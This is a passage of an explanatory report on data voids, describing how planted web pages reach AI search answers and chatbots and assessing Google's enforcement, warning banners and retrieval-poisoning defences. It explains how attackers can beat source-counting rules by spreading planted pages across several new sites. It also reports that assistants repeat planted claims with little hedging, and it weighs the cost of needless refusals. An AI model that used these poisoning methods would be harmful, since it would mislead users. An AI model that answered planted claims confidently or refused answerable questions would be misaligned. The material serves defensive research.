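When Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* covered the Cornell Tech paper, Google hadn't explained how it would enforce its policy on AI answers. In the paper, a single page from a site that hosts users' posts turned up for as many as 48 percent of the queries on a topic. A platform's moderators could therefore protect many answers by watching a few popular pages, but data voids have no such pages.

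### How far a removal reaches

A removal is most likely to carry over when the assistant uses the same index as the search engine. If Google deletes a page from its index, AI Overviews can no longer retrieve it. Demotion is less dependable, because an assistant may read every result it receives, not just the first few.

Google's decision doesn't bind other companies, so the page stays available to ChatGPT, for example, until OpenAI and its search partners act too. Even Google's own penalties don't always apply to all its users. For example, Google prohibits publishing outside material on a well-known site mainly to exploit that site's ranking. A manual action under this rule affects search results in most of the world, but not in the European Economic Area, where Google may instead rank the offending section separately from the rest of the site.

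Copies also limit what removing a page can achieve. In *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026), a search consultant describes how the author of a new book about search optimisation paid about $80 for a press release that called the book "bestselling". Hundreds of sites carried the release, including those of the Associated Press and Yahoo, and Google's AI Overviews then recommended the book as a bestseller. Removing one copy would have left the claim on all the other sites. An AI company may also hold copies of pages that have since disappeared from the web, and will keep using them until it checks the pages again.

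Removing a page also does not undo what a model has already learned from it in training. This matters most for planted pages that have been online for years.

### Who reports a rare query

Google asks users to report spam and uses the reports mainly to improve its automated systems. At an event in Barcelona in autumn 2026, its staff told website owners that the company builds new spam filters from user feedback, according to Schwartz. Such feedback works much better for popular queries. If one in every 1,000 people who see a bad answer reports it, a query with 100,000 searches a month would produce 100 reports in that time, while a query with 200 would produce one report every five months.

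The real rate for a data void is probably lower still, because people report an answer only if they realise it is wrong. Someone who reads bad advice about a weedy lawn may know better or see a different answer further down the page, but a parent who asks about Ulvexa has nothing to compare the answer with. Nobody else has much reason to complain either, because an invented supplement has no rightful owner. The counterfeiters were up against Louis Vuitton and Chanel, which had trademarks to defend and lawyers to defend them.

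Google's John Mueller has said that search systems eventually recognise such tricks once people overuse them (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). That is plausible for a trick that thousands of companies copy, but a manipulator who uses it once, on a term nobody else is watching, may never create a pattern for those systems to recognise.

Search companies could look for abuse themselves instead of waiting for reports. For example, they could flag terms that suddenly attract searches but return only one or two pages, and pass the most worrying ones to staff. A company with search records could find far more voids than Guerra and colleagues did by questioning ChatGPT.

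### Human judgement and unfair demotion

Human reviewers are most useful when a page's measurable features don't show whether it is genuine. A ranking system can hardly distinguish the village's water results from the page about Ulvexa, but a reviewer can phone the village or ask the seller for evidence.

Software shouldn't remove pages on its own, because many of the pages it flags may be honest. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pages about rare terms, 20 are planted. A detector that catches 90 percent of the planted pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones would flag 18 planted pages and 49 honest ones. If removal were automatic, almost three quarters of the pages removed would be honest, but a person could check all 67 in a few days.

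Under Google's rule against exploiting another site's reputation, reviewers consider whether a page's design and quality match the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for it and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, a business publication carries an unsigned article about cannabis oils, copied from an online marketplace, and Google would probably act against it. In another, a freelancer interviews chefs for a news site's new cooking section under its editors' supervision, and Google probably wouldn't act. These distinctions are sensible but concern who controls a page, not whether it is true, so a false article with a named author and a careful layout might well pass.

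Reviewers also make mistakes, which may seriously harm an honest publisher. The owner of a penalised site can ask Google to reconsider and, in some cases, go to mediation. In the European Economic Area, Google also promises a quick reply and more detailed reasons for decisions under the site reputation rule. Search Engine Roundtable, covering the August 2025 spam update, reported Google as saying that recovery from an automatic demotion can take many months.

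Site owners may find it even harder to contest exclusion from AI answers, because they may see no sign of it. Search Engine Journal notes that no dashboard shows them whether an AI answer cited their page.

Wrongful removals do the most harm in data voids. Readers lose very little if Google mistakenly removes one of forty good pages about lawns, but removing the village's water test results would leave them with nothing on the subject. Google could limit the damage by barring doubtful pages from AI answers while keeping their links in search results, as it does with adult communities on Reddit. A resident could still find the test results with an ordinary search, although an AI assistant would have nothing to base an answer on.

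## Warnings and declining to answer

A search company that can't tell whether a page is honest can leave it in the results and warn people that the results may be poor, or keep the links but withhold the AI summary. For either step, the company only has to notice that there is little reliable material about Ulvexa, which should be easier than checking whether the page's claim is true. An honest page that the company wrongly suspects also stays available. Google has put warning banners above its ordinary results and limited when AI Overviews appear.

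### Google's three banners

Google introduced three warning banners between 2020 and 2022. The first appears when Google can't find pages that match the query well, and says that there "aren't many great matches". The second, from 2021, is for new topics. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Search notice warns searchers when results are new and possibly unreliable*, it tells people that the results are changing quickly and that reliable sources can take time to appear. Slashdot's *Google Starts Warning Users If Search Results Are Likely To Be Poor*, a repost of a Guardian report, describes it as part of Google's effort to deal with data voids. The third, from 2022, appears when Google has little confidence in the results overall, and says that some of them "may not have reliable information on this topic".

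Only the low-quality banner would help much against the seller of Ulvexa, because the seller's page matches the query perfectly and the results for a name that appears on so few pages hardly change.

Google said little about when it used the banners. To find out, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, 2025) needed many queries that might lead into voids. They collected 1.4 million different queries from social media posts from 2006 to 2023 that linked to a page of search results. They ran all of these on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and saved the first page of results each time.

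About 1 percent of the queries produced a banner, and around 98 percent of those banners were about poor matches. The banner about changing results appeared for only two queries in each of the first two waves and ten in the third, which is to be expected because most of the queries were years old. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 queries in the first wave, fewer in the second and none in the third.

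| Wave | Low-quality banner | Sites' average quality 0.5 or lower | Flagged by the researchers' classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0.021% | 0.83% | 1.16% |
| March 2024 | 0.015% | 0.72% | 0.44% |
| September 2024 | none | 0.63% | 0.72% |

The low-quality banners stopped in August 2024, around the time of an update to Google's ranking. Better results are unlikely to explain the change, because the average quality of the sites, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.782 in the first wave to 0.792 in the third. For queries that had carried the banner in both earlier waves, the average fell from 0.627 in March to 0.619 in September. A search about a conspiracy theory involving parasitic lizards still returned much the same sites supporting the theory, but without the warning. Robertson and colleagues conclude that Google had either switched the banner off or made its threshold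 extremely strict. Their last full wave was in September 2024, so they couldn't determine whether Google has brought the banner back since.

### Counting the voids Google didn't mark

The other two columns of the table are estimates of how many results pages deserved a low-quality banner. One uses existing quality ratings for about 11,500 websites and counts a page as a void if its rated sites average 0.5 or less. The other uses a classifier that the researchers trained on Google's own banners to recognise which combinations of query and websites tended to get one, and counts only pages for which the classifier was at least 90 percent confident. On that basis, there were about 58 times as many low-quality voids as banners in the first wave and 29 times as many in the second.

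These multiples are less reliable than they look. The classifier's test scores imply that it flagged roughly 2 percent of the results pages without a banner. At that rate it would flag nearly 30,000 of the 1.4 million pages even if Google had missed nothing. The 90 percent cutoff reduces the number of flags, but the study doesn't establish how many of the remaining flags were correct. Two people checked the top 20 predictions of each model the researchers tried, and the thousands of lower-ranked predictions are presumably less reliable.

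The site ratings are better support, because they don't depend on Google's choices and still give a similar total. But they often don't match Google's banners on individual results pages. In the first wave, only 17.9 percent of the results pages with a low-quality banner had an average site rating of 0.5 or less, so Google was evidently using something besides the sites' general reputation.

The ratings would also miss a void like Ulvexa, since a new seller's site has no rating. In the first wave, only about 890,000 results pages contained a rated site that wasn't a social media platform.

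These percentages don't show how common data voids are in everyday searching. People sometimes share a link to a search because they want others to find a particular claim, which would make voids more common in this sample than in ordinary use. Robertson and colleagues, however, call their figures a lower bound, partly because only about 0.1 percent of the queries contained a term from their lists of conspiracy theories. Most of the queries were in English, and a rumour from 2016 may have been a void for a day but well covered by the time the researchers searched for it. They estimate that Google's users run into 38.5 million voids a day, but this assumes that people's searches resemble the sample, which they say isn't representative.

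### A banner that came and went

In June 2024, shortly before the low-quality banner disappeared, the researchers repeated the 301 queries from the first wave about every four hours for two and a half weeks. Of these queries, 166 never produced the banner, 40 always did, and 90 sometimes did. The other five returned no results. On average, 3.2 percent of the queries with a banner in one round had lost it by the next.

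Each query's wording stayed the same, so it can't explain why the banner appeared in some rounds and not others. Changes in the results explain some of the inconsistency. For 25 of the 90 inconsistent queries, one page was in the results whenever the banner appeared and absent whenever it didn't. Most of the 90 were harder to explain. A search for "mrna prions" consistently returned anti-vaccine material near the top, but it had a banner in only 56 of the 73 rounds, and no single page's presence explained which rounds had one.

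Robertson and colleagues suspect that the system was inconsistent or partly random, but a fixed rule could produce much the same pattern. If Google scored the whole page of results and many pages were close to the cutoff, small changes in the results would switch the banner on and off. The queries that always had a banner had the most stable results, which fits this explanation. Either way, searchers couldn't conclude much from the absence of a warning.

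Adding a search operator such as "site:", which restricts the results to one website, also kept the banner from appearing. About 1.5 percent of the queries contained an operator, and none of those produced a low-quality banner. Social media users had shared, for example, a search for a "covid vaccine detox" restricted to Natural News, a site with a quality score of zero. Anyone who clicked the link would see a normal-looking page of Google results, all from that site. The banner may have been missing because Google avoided saying which results were unreliable, and it couldn't have stayed vague when they all came from one site. Google has also said that it respects people's choice to look for low-quality material, but someone who follows a shared link may not know that anyone made that choice.

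### What readers do with a warning

A warning banner can have the wrong effect even when it appears at the right time. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, showed 1,200 people imitation Google results for questions about Covid-19 that had no settled answer at the time, such as whether wearing two masks was worthwhile. Some saw Google's banner about quickly changing results, others saw a banner written by the researchers saying that the sources' reputations were unknown, and the rest saw no banner. Each participant clicked one result and then rated how trustworthy the source of one result seemed, from 1 to 5.

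Google's banner had no detectable effect. The researchers' banner lowered the average rating of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. Too few people rated the false results to show whether the researchers' banner also lowered trust in those, so it's unclear from the experiment whether it helped people distinguish true from false.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues call the drop in trust a possible backfire effect, which seems a bit harsh on the participants. The researchers had deliberately attached unfamiliar website names to the results, so the banner was accurate, and trusting unknown sources a little less is a reasonable response. But the banner gave people no way to know which of the ten results to doubt.

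The false results were also much cruder than a typical planted page. Some made claims like "Covid is a hoax". Across the researchers' three experiments, only 2.6 percent of the people who saw a false result clicked on it. The participants were younger, more liberal and more supportive of vaccination than the general population. A worried parent reading a professional-looking page about a supplement may well react differently.

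Warnings about particular items have worked better. *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024) reports 21 experiments in which labels on false posts reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. But someone has to establish that a post is false before labelling it, and in a data void, usually nobody has done so.

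### Searching to check a story

People often search because they doubt something, and many media literacy courses tell them to. In a data void, searching can make them more likely to believe a false claim. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The table shows how much searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true, in percentage points.

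| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. As in 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, new articles about Covid-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. Separate groups, with recorded Google results | +10.7 | +15.0 |

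In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of the people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed an article changed theirs to "false". In the third experiment, the effect was about as large months later, which suggests that voids may not close by themselves.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, mainly those from low-quality sources. The effect on true articles from mainstream sources was small or inconsistent. So whether searching helps overall depends partly on how much of what people check is true.

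The fifth experiment recorded the Google results each person saw. Belief in false articles rose among people for whom at least 10 percent of the results were unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiments because the researchers didn't randomly assign people good or bad results. People who got bad results had often used different search terms. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other searches.

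One of the articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches that mentioned famine, 63 percent of those with the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of those without it did. An AI assistant that dropped "engineered" when rewriting the question would avoid this void, which no warning banner could do, but one that kept the phrase would retrieve the same unreliable pages as the searcher.

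A smaller study found the opposite effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average credibility rating for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They were already fairly sceptical, and plenty of good material about Covid-19 was available. But Aslett and colleagues also tested Covid-19 articles, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that searching helps when it leads to good pages, but people can't count on finding them.

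### When Google withholds its AI summary

Google first had to explain publicly how AI Overviews behave in data voids soon after it launched them in the United States in May 2024. Users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, many of them fake but some genuine. Google's post *AI Overviews*, which PPC Land dates to May 30, 2024, uses the question "How many rocks should I eat?" as its main example. Practically nobody had asked Google this before, and few websites discussed it seriously. But a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject, which the Overview relied on and linked to.

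Google blamed such errors on misunderstood queries, misread pages and data voids, and said Overviews generally didn't hallucinate. It made more than a dozen changes. Those most relevant to voids were better detection of nonsensical queries, less use of satire, and limits on forum posts and other user-generated material that might mislead. It also restricted Overviews for queries where they hadn't proved helpful, and said it aimed not to show them for hard news.

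These changes suited the rocks question, which is absurd and led to a joke. They would do less for a parent asking about Ulvexa, because the question is sensible and the seller's page is serious. Google's more general safeguard, showing only information that the top web results supported, doesn't help when the top result is the planted page. Google also reported that fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an Overview produced an answer that broke its content policies. But those policies cover things like harmful or obscene material, so the figure doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong.

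Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) announced improvements meant to limit Overviews in data voids, where uncommon or nonsensical searches turn up little good material. It also said that Overviews might not appear for breaking stories, and that AI Mode would generally show ordinary links when Google lacked confidence in its answer, especially on current events. The May edition, *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), kept the commitment on data voids but left out the remarks about breaking stories and current events. Google may have decided to answer more of those questions, or may just have shortened the text. In June 2026 a Google help page still told users that AI Mode sometimes gives links when confidence in an AI response isn't high enough. Google doesn't publish the threshold in any of these documents, or how often queries fall below it.

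Outsiders' observations since then suggest that the limits are loose. AI Overviews repeated Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog contest in February 2026, almost a year after Google announced its improvements for data voids. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that Overviews often appear even when Google can't match the query to any pages. When Schwartz entered a random string of letters, the Overview suggested that it might be a typo and asked what help was needed. That response was sensible and made no false claim, but a random string is the easy case because there is no planted page for the Overview to repeat.

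The way people ask about obscure things may also make an Overview more likely. Xu and colleagues found Overviews for 13.7 percent of trending queries overall, but for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. Someone who has just heard of Ulvexa is quite likely to type a question. Trending queries usually have more coverage than data voids, though, so both rates could be quite different for rare terms.

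When Google declines to answer, readers still get the ordinary links. For Ulvexa, those links make it obvious that the information comes from a shop. But they are not a fully safe fallback, because many people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments believed a false story after reading ordinary results.

### Warnings inside an answer

If the evidence is thin, a chatbot has to refuse, hedge or describe what it found, because it has no page of links to fall back on. Describing the evidence is usually best. "The only pages I found about Ulvexa belong to the company that sells it" is true whether or not the supplement works, and it gives a parent a specific reason to be suspicious. Google's banners couldn't be this specific, because their wording was fixed and Google didn't want to accuse a particular site. A language model can use the pages it retrieves to write a different warning for each question.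 In principle, warnings should therefore work better in an AI answer than they did above a list of links.

In practice, AI assistants often leave out warnings. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, only 27 percent of the answers that drew on planted pages contained any hedge or warning. Confident wording isn't a reliable sign of good evidence. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, tested AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2026. Its report, *Google Search*, says that both features gave right and wrong answers with the same confidence and treated forum posts as equal in authority to medical institutions.

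Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* does warn users that Overviews can make mistakes and that they should double-check. The warning applies to every answer, so it can't show users that an answer about Ulvexa deserves more doubt than one about weedy lawns. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages didn't support 11 percent of the claims in Overviews, which a careful reader could discover by opening the links. But opening the links wouldn't expose a false claim that an Overview had copied from the seller's page, because that page would support it.

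Some models can recognise thin evidence, as Claude did with the reported capture of Volnoye. But a model can also be too cautious, as Claude was when Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for a real program. A test that counted only missed warnings would give a perfect score to an assistant that refused everything, so the test also has to include obscure questions that have good answers, alongside those whose answers were planted.

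### Missed voids and needless refusals

Because data voids are rare, automatic refusals raise the same problem of false alarms as automatic removals. Suppose people ask an assistant 100,000 questions, of which 800 (0.8 percent) fall in voids, a share well within the range that Robertson and colleagues found in their sample. The assistant declines to answer whenever its detector, which has three settings, flags a question. The accuracy figures are invented.

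| Setting | Voids caught | Voids missed | Needless refusals | Share of refusals that involve a void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed (catches 30% of voids, flags 0.1% of other questions) | 240 | 560 | 99 | 71% |
| Medium (60% and 1%) | 480 | 320 | 992 | 33% |
| Strict (90% and 5%) | 720 | 80 | 4,960 | 13% |

Going from the relaxed setting to medium catches 240 more voids and adds 893 needless refusals, or about four per extra void. Going from medium to strict catches another 240 but adds about 17 needless refusals for each. The strict setting is therefore worth using only if missing a void does more than 17 times as much harm as refusing a question the assistant could have answered well.

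Most voids don't contain a planted page. If only one missed void in ten leads to a false answer, the strict setting is justified only when a false answer is at least about 165 times as harmful as a needless refusal. A false answer about a child's medicine could easily be that harmful, but one about who won a hot-dog contest couldn't, so it makes sense to use different settings for different subjects. Google already says it requires more reliable sources for questions about health and money.

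The assistant could also run the detector only on rare questions. Suppose 15,000 of the questions are rare, including 700 of the 800 voids. At the strict setting, the detector would catch 630 voids and cause 715 needless refusals. The assistant would miss 90 more voids than if it checked every question, but it would avoid more than 4,200 needless refusals. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because honest questions about obscure subjects look more like voids than questions about lawns do. A manipulator could also get around the check by making the term popular before the detector's records caught up.

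The table still overstates the benefit of refusing, because it counts every refusal in a void as a success. Some voids contain an accurate page, such as the village's page of tap water results. If half of the voids have such a page, the strict setting turns away 360 people who would have received a correct answer, on top of the 4,960 needless refusals.

When the detector is wrong, a specific warning does much less harm than a refusal. A resident who reads that the results come only from the village's own website still learns whether the water is safe. The assistant could therefore use the strict setting to decide when to describe its sources, and the relaxed one to decide when to refuse. A vague warning wouldn't work as well. At the strict setting, 87 percent of the warnings would appear on questions outside any void, and people would probably soon stop reading them.

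## Cross-checking sources, and publishing reliable ones

A reader who doubts a web page can check it against another. An AI assistant can likewise compare everything it retrieves before it answers, and computer scientists have built several defences on this idea, some with mathematical guarantees. But the comparison needs reliable pages, and in a data void someone may have to publish them first.

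### One answer from each passage

When a model reads all its passages together, a single planted one can affect how it treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers the question separately from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. The system then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of them.

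For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and an attacker plants one, which pushes out the honest passage in last place. If seven of the nine remaining honest passages support answer A and two support B, the planted passage can bring B up to three votes at most, so A wins whatever the attacker writes. A wins whenever its lead among the remaining honest passages is greater than the number of planted ones.

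Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore picks out the keywords in each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the model's next-word predictions across the passages.

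Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG would answer about 70 percent of their multiple-choice questions correctly when one passage in ten was planted, whatever that passage contained. For questions needing short written answers, they could prove it for only 26 to 38 percent, depending on the model and the questions. Those figures assume the worst possible attack, and RobustRAG did better against the attacks they actually ran. On one set of questions, an undefended system gave the attacker's answer 80 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the keyword version of RobustRAG. The models tested are small and old, but the arithmetic of the vote doesn't depend on the model. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

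### Adding rank and reliability

RobustRAG gives every passage the same weight. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also uses the search engine's ranking. Its system answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of the set with higher-ranked passages. In an example with five passages, the first three are compatible, and so are the first, second and fifth, so the system keeps the first three.

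The model then writes its answer from the full text of those passages, which preserves more detail than a list of keywords. With GPT-4o-mini, hidden instructions in the top passage reduced accuracy on one set of questions from 77 to 49 percent without the defence, and from 76 to 70 percent with it. When the instructions were in the tenth passage, they did not reduce the defended system's accuracy.

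For longer lists of results, the system repeatedly draws small samples, choosing high-ranked passages more often. In one test with 50 passages, the system relied on the planted one 61 percent of the time when that passage ranked first, 12 percent when it ranked 25th and less than 1 percent when it ranked last.

Xiang and colleagues decided against using rank because attackers can manipulate it. Three of them later worked on ReliabilityRAG, which treats a high rank as hard to obtain because search engines have fought spam for decades. That makes sense for popular queries, but a planted page can rank first in a data void with hardly any competition, so the earlier caution fits better there. Shen and colleagues also expect that for niche queries the top few pages may deserve most of the weight, which in a void could give the planted page most of the influence.

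Several systems from 2026 compare passages in other ways. One of them, described in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), represents each combination of passages as a list of numbers, finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations, and uses the combination at its centre. Its guarantee requires most of the combinations to be free of planted passages. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. If two of the passages are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are planted, only 21 are clean. In a test with a fifth of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time and the system answered 71 percent of the questions correctly.

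*RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a filter that removes passages whose numerical representations differ from the rest, and its guarantee also assumes an honest majority. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply a passage's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type of source, much like the toy formula for source ranking. On 120 health documents, this raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. But the test assumed that document labels revealed which sources had low credibility, and the seller of Ulvexa wouldn't supply one.

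### One vote to nil

The vote goes wrong in a data void because most of the retrieved pages don't answer the question. The table compares the results for five passages under a simple vote and under a rule that requires at least two sites to support an answer.

| Situation | True answer | Planted answer | Silent | Simple vote | Two sites required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered subject | 4 | 1 | 0 | True | True |
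| Void, one planted page | 0 | 1 | 4 | Planted | No answer |
| Void, planted pages on two sites | 0 | 2 | 3 | Planted | Planted |
| Void, one honest page | 1 | 0 | 4 | True | No answer |
| Void, one planted page and one correction | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie | No answer |
| Void, one planted page and two corrections | 2 | 1 | 2 | True | True |

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a robust answer is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, they write, even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone.

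Under RobustRAG's own settings, a single planted page can get through when few passages give an answer. For short answers, the system dropped every "I don't know", then kept a keyword only if it appeared in at least a fifth of the remaining answers, or in three if that was fewer. When ten passages give answers, a keyword must appear in two of them, so a claim found only on the planted page fails. When five or fewer passages give answers, one appearance is enough, so the planted page's keywords survive, including when it is the only page that gives an answer. Keywords from any honest pages that gave answers also survive, so the model may still choose correctly.

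ReliabilityRAG also drops passages that don't answer the query before it looks for contradictions. Shen and colleagues did this so that irrelevant pages wouldn't form the largest consistent set, which is sensible for an ordinary query. In a data void, though, it leaves only the planted page, which then forms the largest consistent set by itself.

A subject with plenty of coverage can have the same problem. Many honest pages describe the 2026 Singapore Airshow, but none would explain why the small aircraft were red. They don't contradict the fictional professor, so a contradiction check would find nothing.

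A filter that removes unusual passages might instead catch the only page about Ulvexa, since it could look like an outlier among nine pages about other supplements. That would stop the seller, but the same filter could remove the only page with a village's water test results. The nine other pages might also be too varied to form a cluster, leaving the filter no reliable majority to compare passages with.

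Asking several models doesn't help either if they all read the same pages. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports a test in which all the retrieved text was poisoned. Models from three companies had an agreement score of 0.96 and were wrong 99 percent of the time.

### What a second source costs a manipulator

The two-site rule does stop the attack that Guerra and colleagues tested, in which each void contained one planted page. A manipulator can respond by publishing more. In their experiment, a page on a new site that Google had been told about reached an answer 29 percent of the time. If pages succeed independently of each other, the chance that at least two of them reach the same answer rises like this:

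| Planted pages, each on its own new site | Chance that at least two reach the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 83% |

Four pages would therefore do slightly better under the rule than one page did without it. If success depends mainly on the term, two might be nearly enough, because the pages would tend to reach the answer together. A language model can write the extra pages in minutes, so the main expense is a few web addresses.

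The rule is harder on honest publishers. The engineer with the new valve and the village with its water results would each need a second site to report the facts before an assistant would mention them. An assistant could keep these facts by using the rule only to decide how to word its answer. It could attribute a claim found on only one site to that site, and state a claim as fact only when independent sources supported it.

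### When two sources are really one

A second source is useful only if it could have exposed a mistake in the first. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each page is right 65 percent of the time. If two independent pages agree, their answer is 78 percent likely to be right. If five agree, it is 96 percent likely to be right. But if four of those five pages copied the fifth, their answer is only 65 percent likely to be right.

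Most real cases fall between full independence and pure copying. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for measurements with normally distributed errors. If *k* sources have errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent sources. Five sources are worth about 1.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.5, and about 1.1 at 0.9.

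Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source only once can make its answers worse. They gave four recent models six reports about an unknown fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and the models were told how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. The researchers could therefore calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give. In one condition, they told the models to count only the earliest report from each source.

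When the three reports from a source were independent, following this instruction meant discarding useful evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases and moved further from the correct probability. GPT-6 Luna followed it closely in only 165 cases, yet its answers improved because it had handled the evidence badly without the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers got worse when the reports were independent and better when they were exact copies. So a developer would have to test the instruction on each model. The researchers also told their models how closely the reports were related, whereas an assistant would have to work this out for web pages itself.

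The easiest check is to compare the text of pages, and search engines already group near-identical ones. Comparing text would catch the hundreds of copies of a press release that called a new book a bestseller, but not pages that a language model had written separately from the same instructions.

Checking who runs the sites is harder to evade. Investigators traced the Pravda network to one web company, so 50 of its sites that repeat a story should count as one source at most. But tracing the network took a government agency, and nobody will do the same work for two small sites about a supplement. An assistant could at least check whether a site covered other subjects before the term existed. Sites created in the same week for the same product should barely count as separate sources. Manipulators can weaken this check by buying old sites, but that makes the attack more expensive.

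Shared mistakes are another clue that sources aren't independent. If two pages give the same wrong date for an event, one probably copied the other. Shao and colleagues point to methods for combining databases that estimate from the data how far sources depend on each other and weight their votes accordingly. These methods work best with many claims to compare, but a data void may contain only one.

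The most useful check is probably whether the second page has its own evidence. A blog that quotes the seller's page has none, whereas a pharmacist who has had a bottle of Ulvexa analysed adds a great deal. A manipulator could invent the pharmacist, so the assistant would have to confirm the analysis somewhere the manipulator doesn't control, such as the laboratory's website.

The assistant shouldn't rely on a page's stated origins. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changed how much weight models gave a piece of evidence, even when nothing confirmed that the evidence came from that source. The search system can check a page's origins better because it has the page's real address and history.

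### The Nellie Ohr case

Rules that count sources can only count pages that exist. Publishing a reliable page changes the count, and both search engines and AI assistants can use the page without any change to their software.

*Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) traces how two sides filled the data void around Nellie Ohr, a little-known woman whose husband worked at the US Department of Justice. In mid-2017 her name began to appear in what the researchers describe as a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. Followers of the far-right QAnon movement spread it early on, and influential conservative sites took it up in 2018. Little else about her was online, so people who searched for her name found pages attacking the investigation.

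The researchers searched Google for the name with a series of end dates, to approximate what people would have found at each point. They sorted the top 50 results into pages that used the name to discredit the investigation, pages that debunked the connection, and irrelevant pages. These categories don't quite match whether a page was true.

They measured each side's prominence by adding up 1/rank for all its pages. A side with pages ranked first and fourth scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, which beats a side with pages ranked second, third and fifth, at 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 = 1.03. The pages attacking the investigation led at first. The lead then alternated between the sides until the results settled after about two years. The debunking pages reached their highest score when searches for the name peaked, which the researchers attribute to coverage by major news outlets. The reconstruction is approximate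 because some pages had no date and others had changed since publication.

### A game between two publishers

Mannino and colleagues then modelled the contest as a game between a disinformer and a mitigator, who publishes corrections. Each has a fixed stock of pages and can publish one per turn. Pages with more PageRank cost more, since getting a correction into a national newspaper takes more effort than posting it on a blog. The researchers compared three strategies for the mitigator:

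- Random publishes the pages in any order.
- Greedy publishes the most influential pages first, whatever they cost.
- Multiobjective balances a page's likely effect against its cost.

They used Wikipedia as a stand-in for the web. For each of four pairs of subjects, such as optimism and pessimism, they created an artificial void by removing the articles that linked to only one of the two. The two sides then put their articles back one at a time. They scored each page by averaging its PageRank with a measure of how well its text matched the search keywords.

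Greedy outperformed the other strategies 95 percent of the time in the first half of the simulation, while Random did so only 3 percent of the time. A 2025 summary by Mannino and colleagues includes the 95 percent figure but omits that it covers only the first half. This restriction matters because the mitigator still lost three of the four contests in the end.

| Disinformer's subject | Mitigator's subject | Pages | Final scores |
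|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative programming languages | Procedural programming languages | 32 and 39 | 3.04 and 1.36 |
| Optimism | Pessimism | 119 and 133 | 3.42 and 2.69 |
| Rationalism | Empiricism | 58 and 117 | 3.04 and 2.70 |
| Classical economics | Keynesian economics | 240 and 90 | 1.41 and 4.97 |

No strategy could have changed the final scores, because once both sides have published everything, the collection contains the same pages whatever order they arrived in. The order affects only who is ahead until then. That matters for a breaking rumour, but much less for a supplement that will be on sale for years.

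Publishing a lot of pages didn't guarantee success either. The mitigator had more pages in all three contests it lost, and far fewer in the one it won. A few pages on well-connected sites may therefore help more than dozens of posts on obscure ones. The pages Guerra and colleagues planted on neglected new sites never reached an answer, so a correction on such a site would probably do no better.

When the researchers applied the strategies to the pages about Ohr, Greedy would have put the debunking pages ahead for more of the early turns. The order in which those pages actually appeared did about as well as a random order, perhaps because their publishers weren't coordinating.

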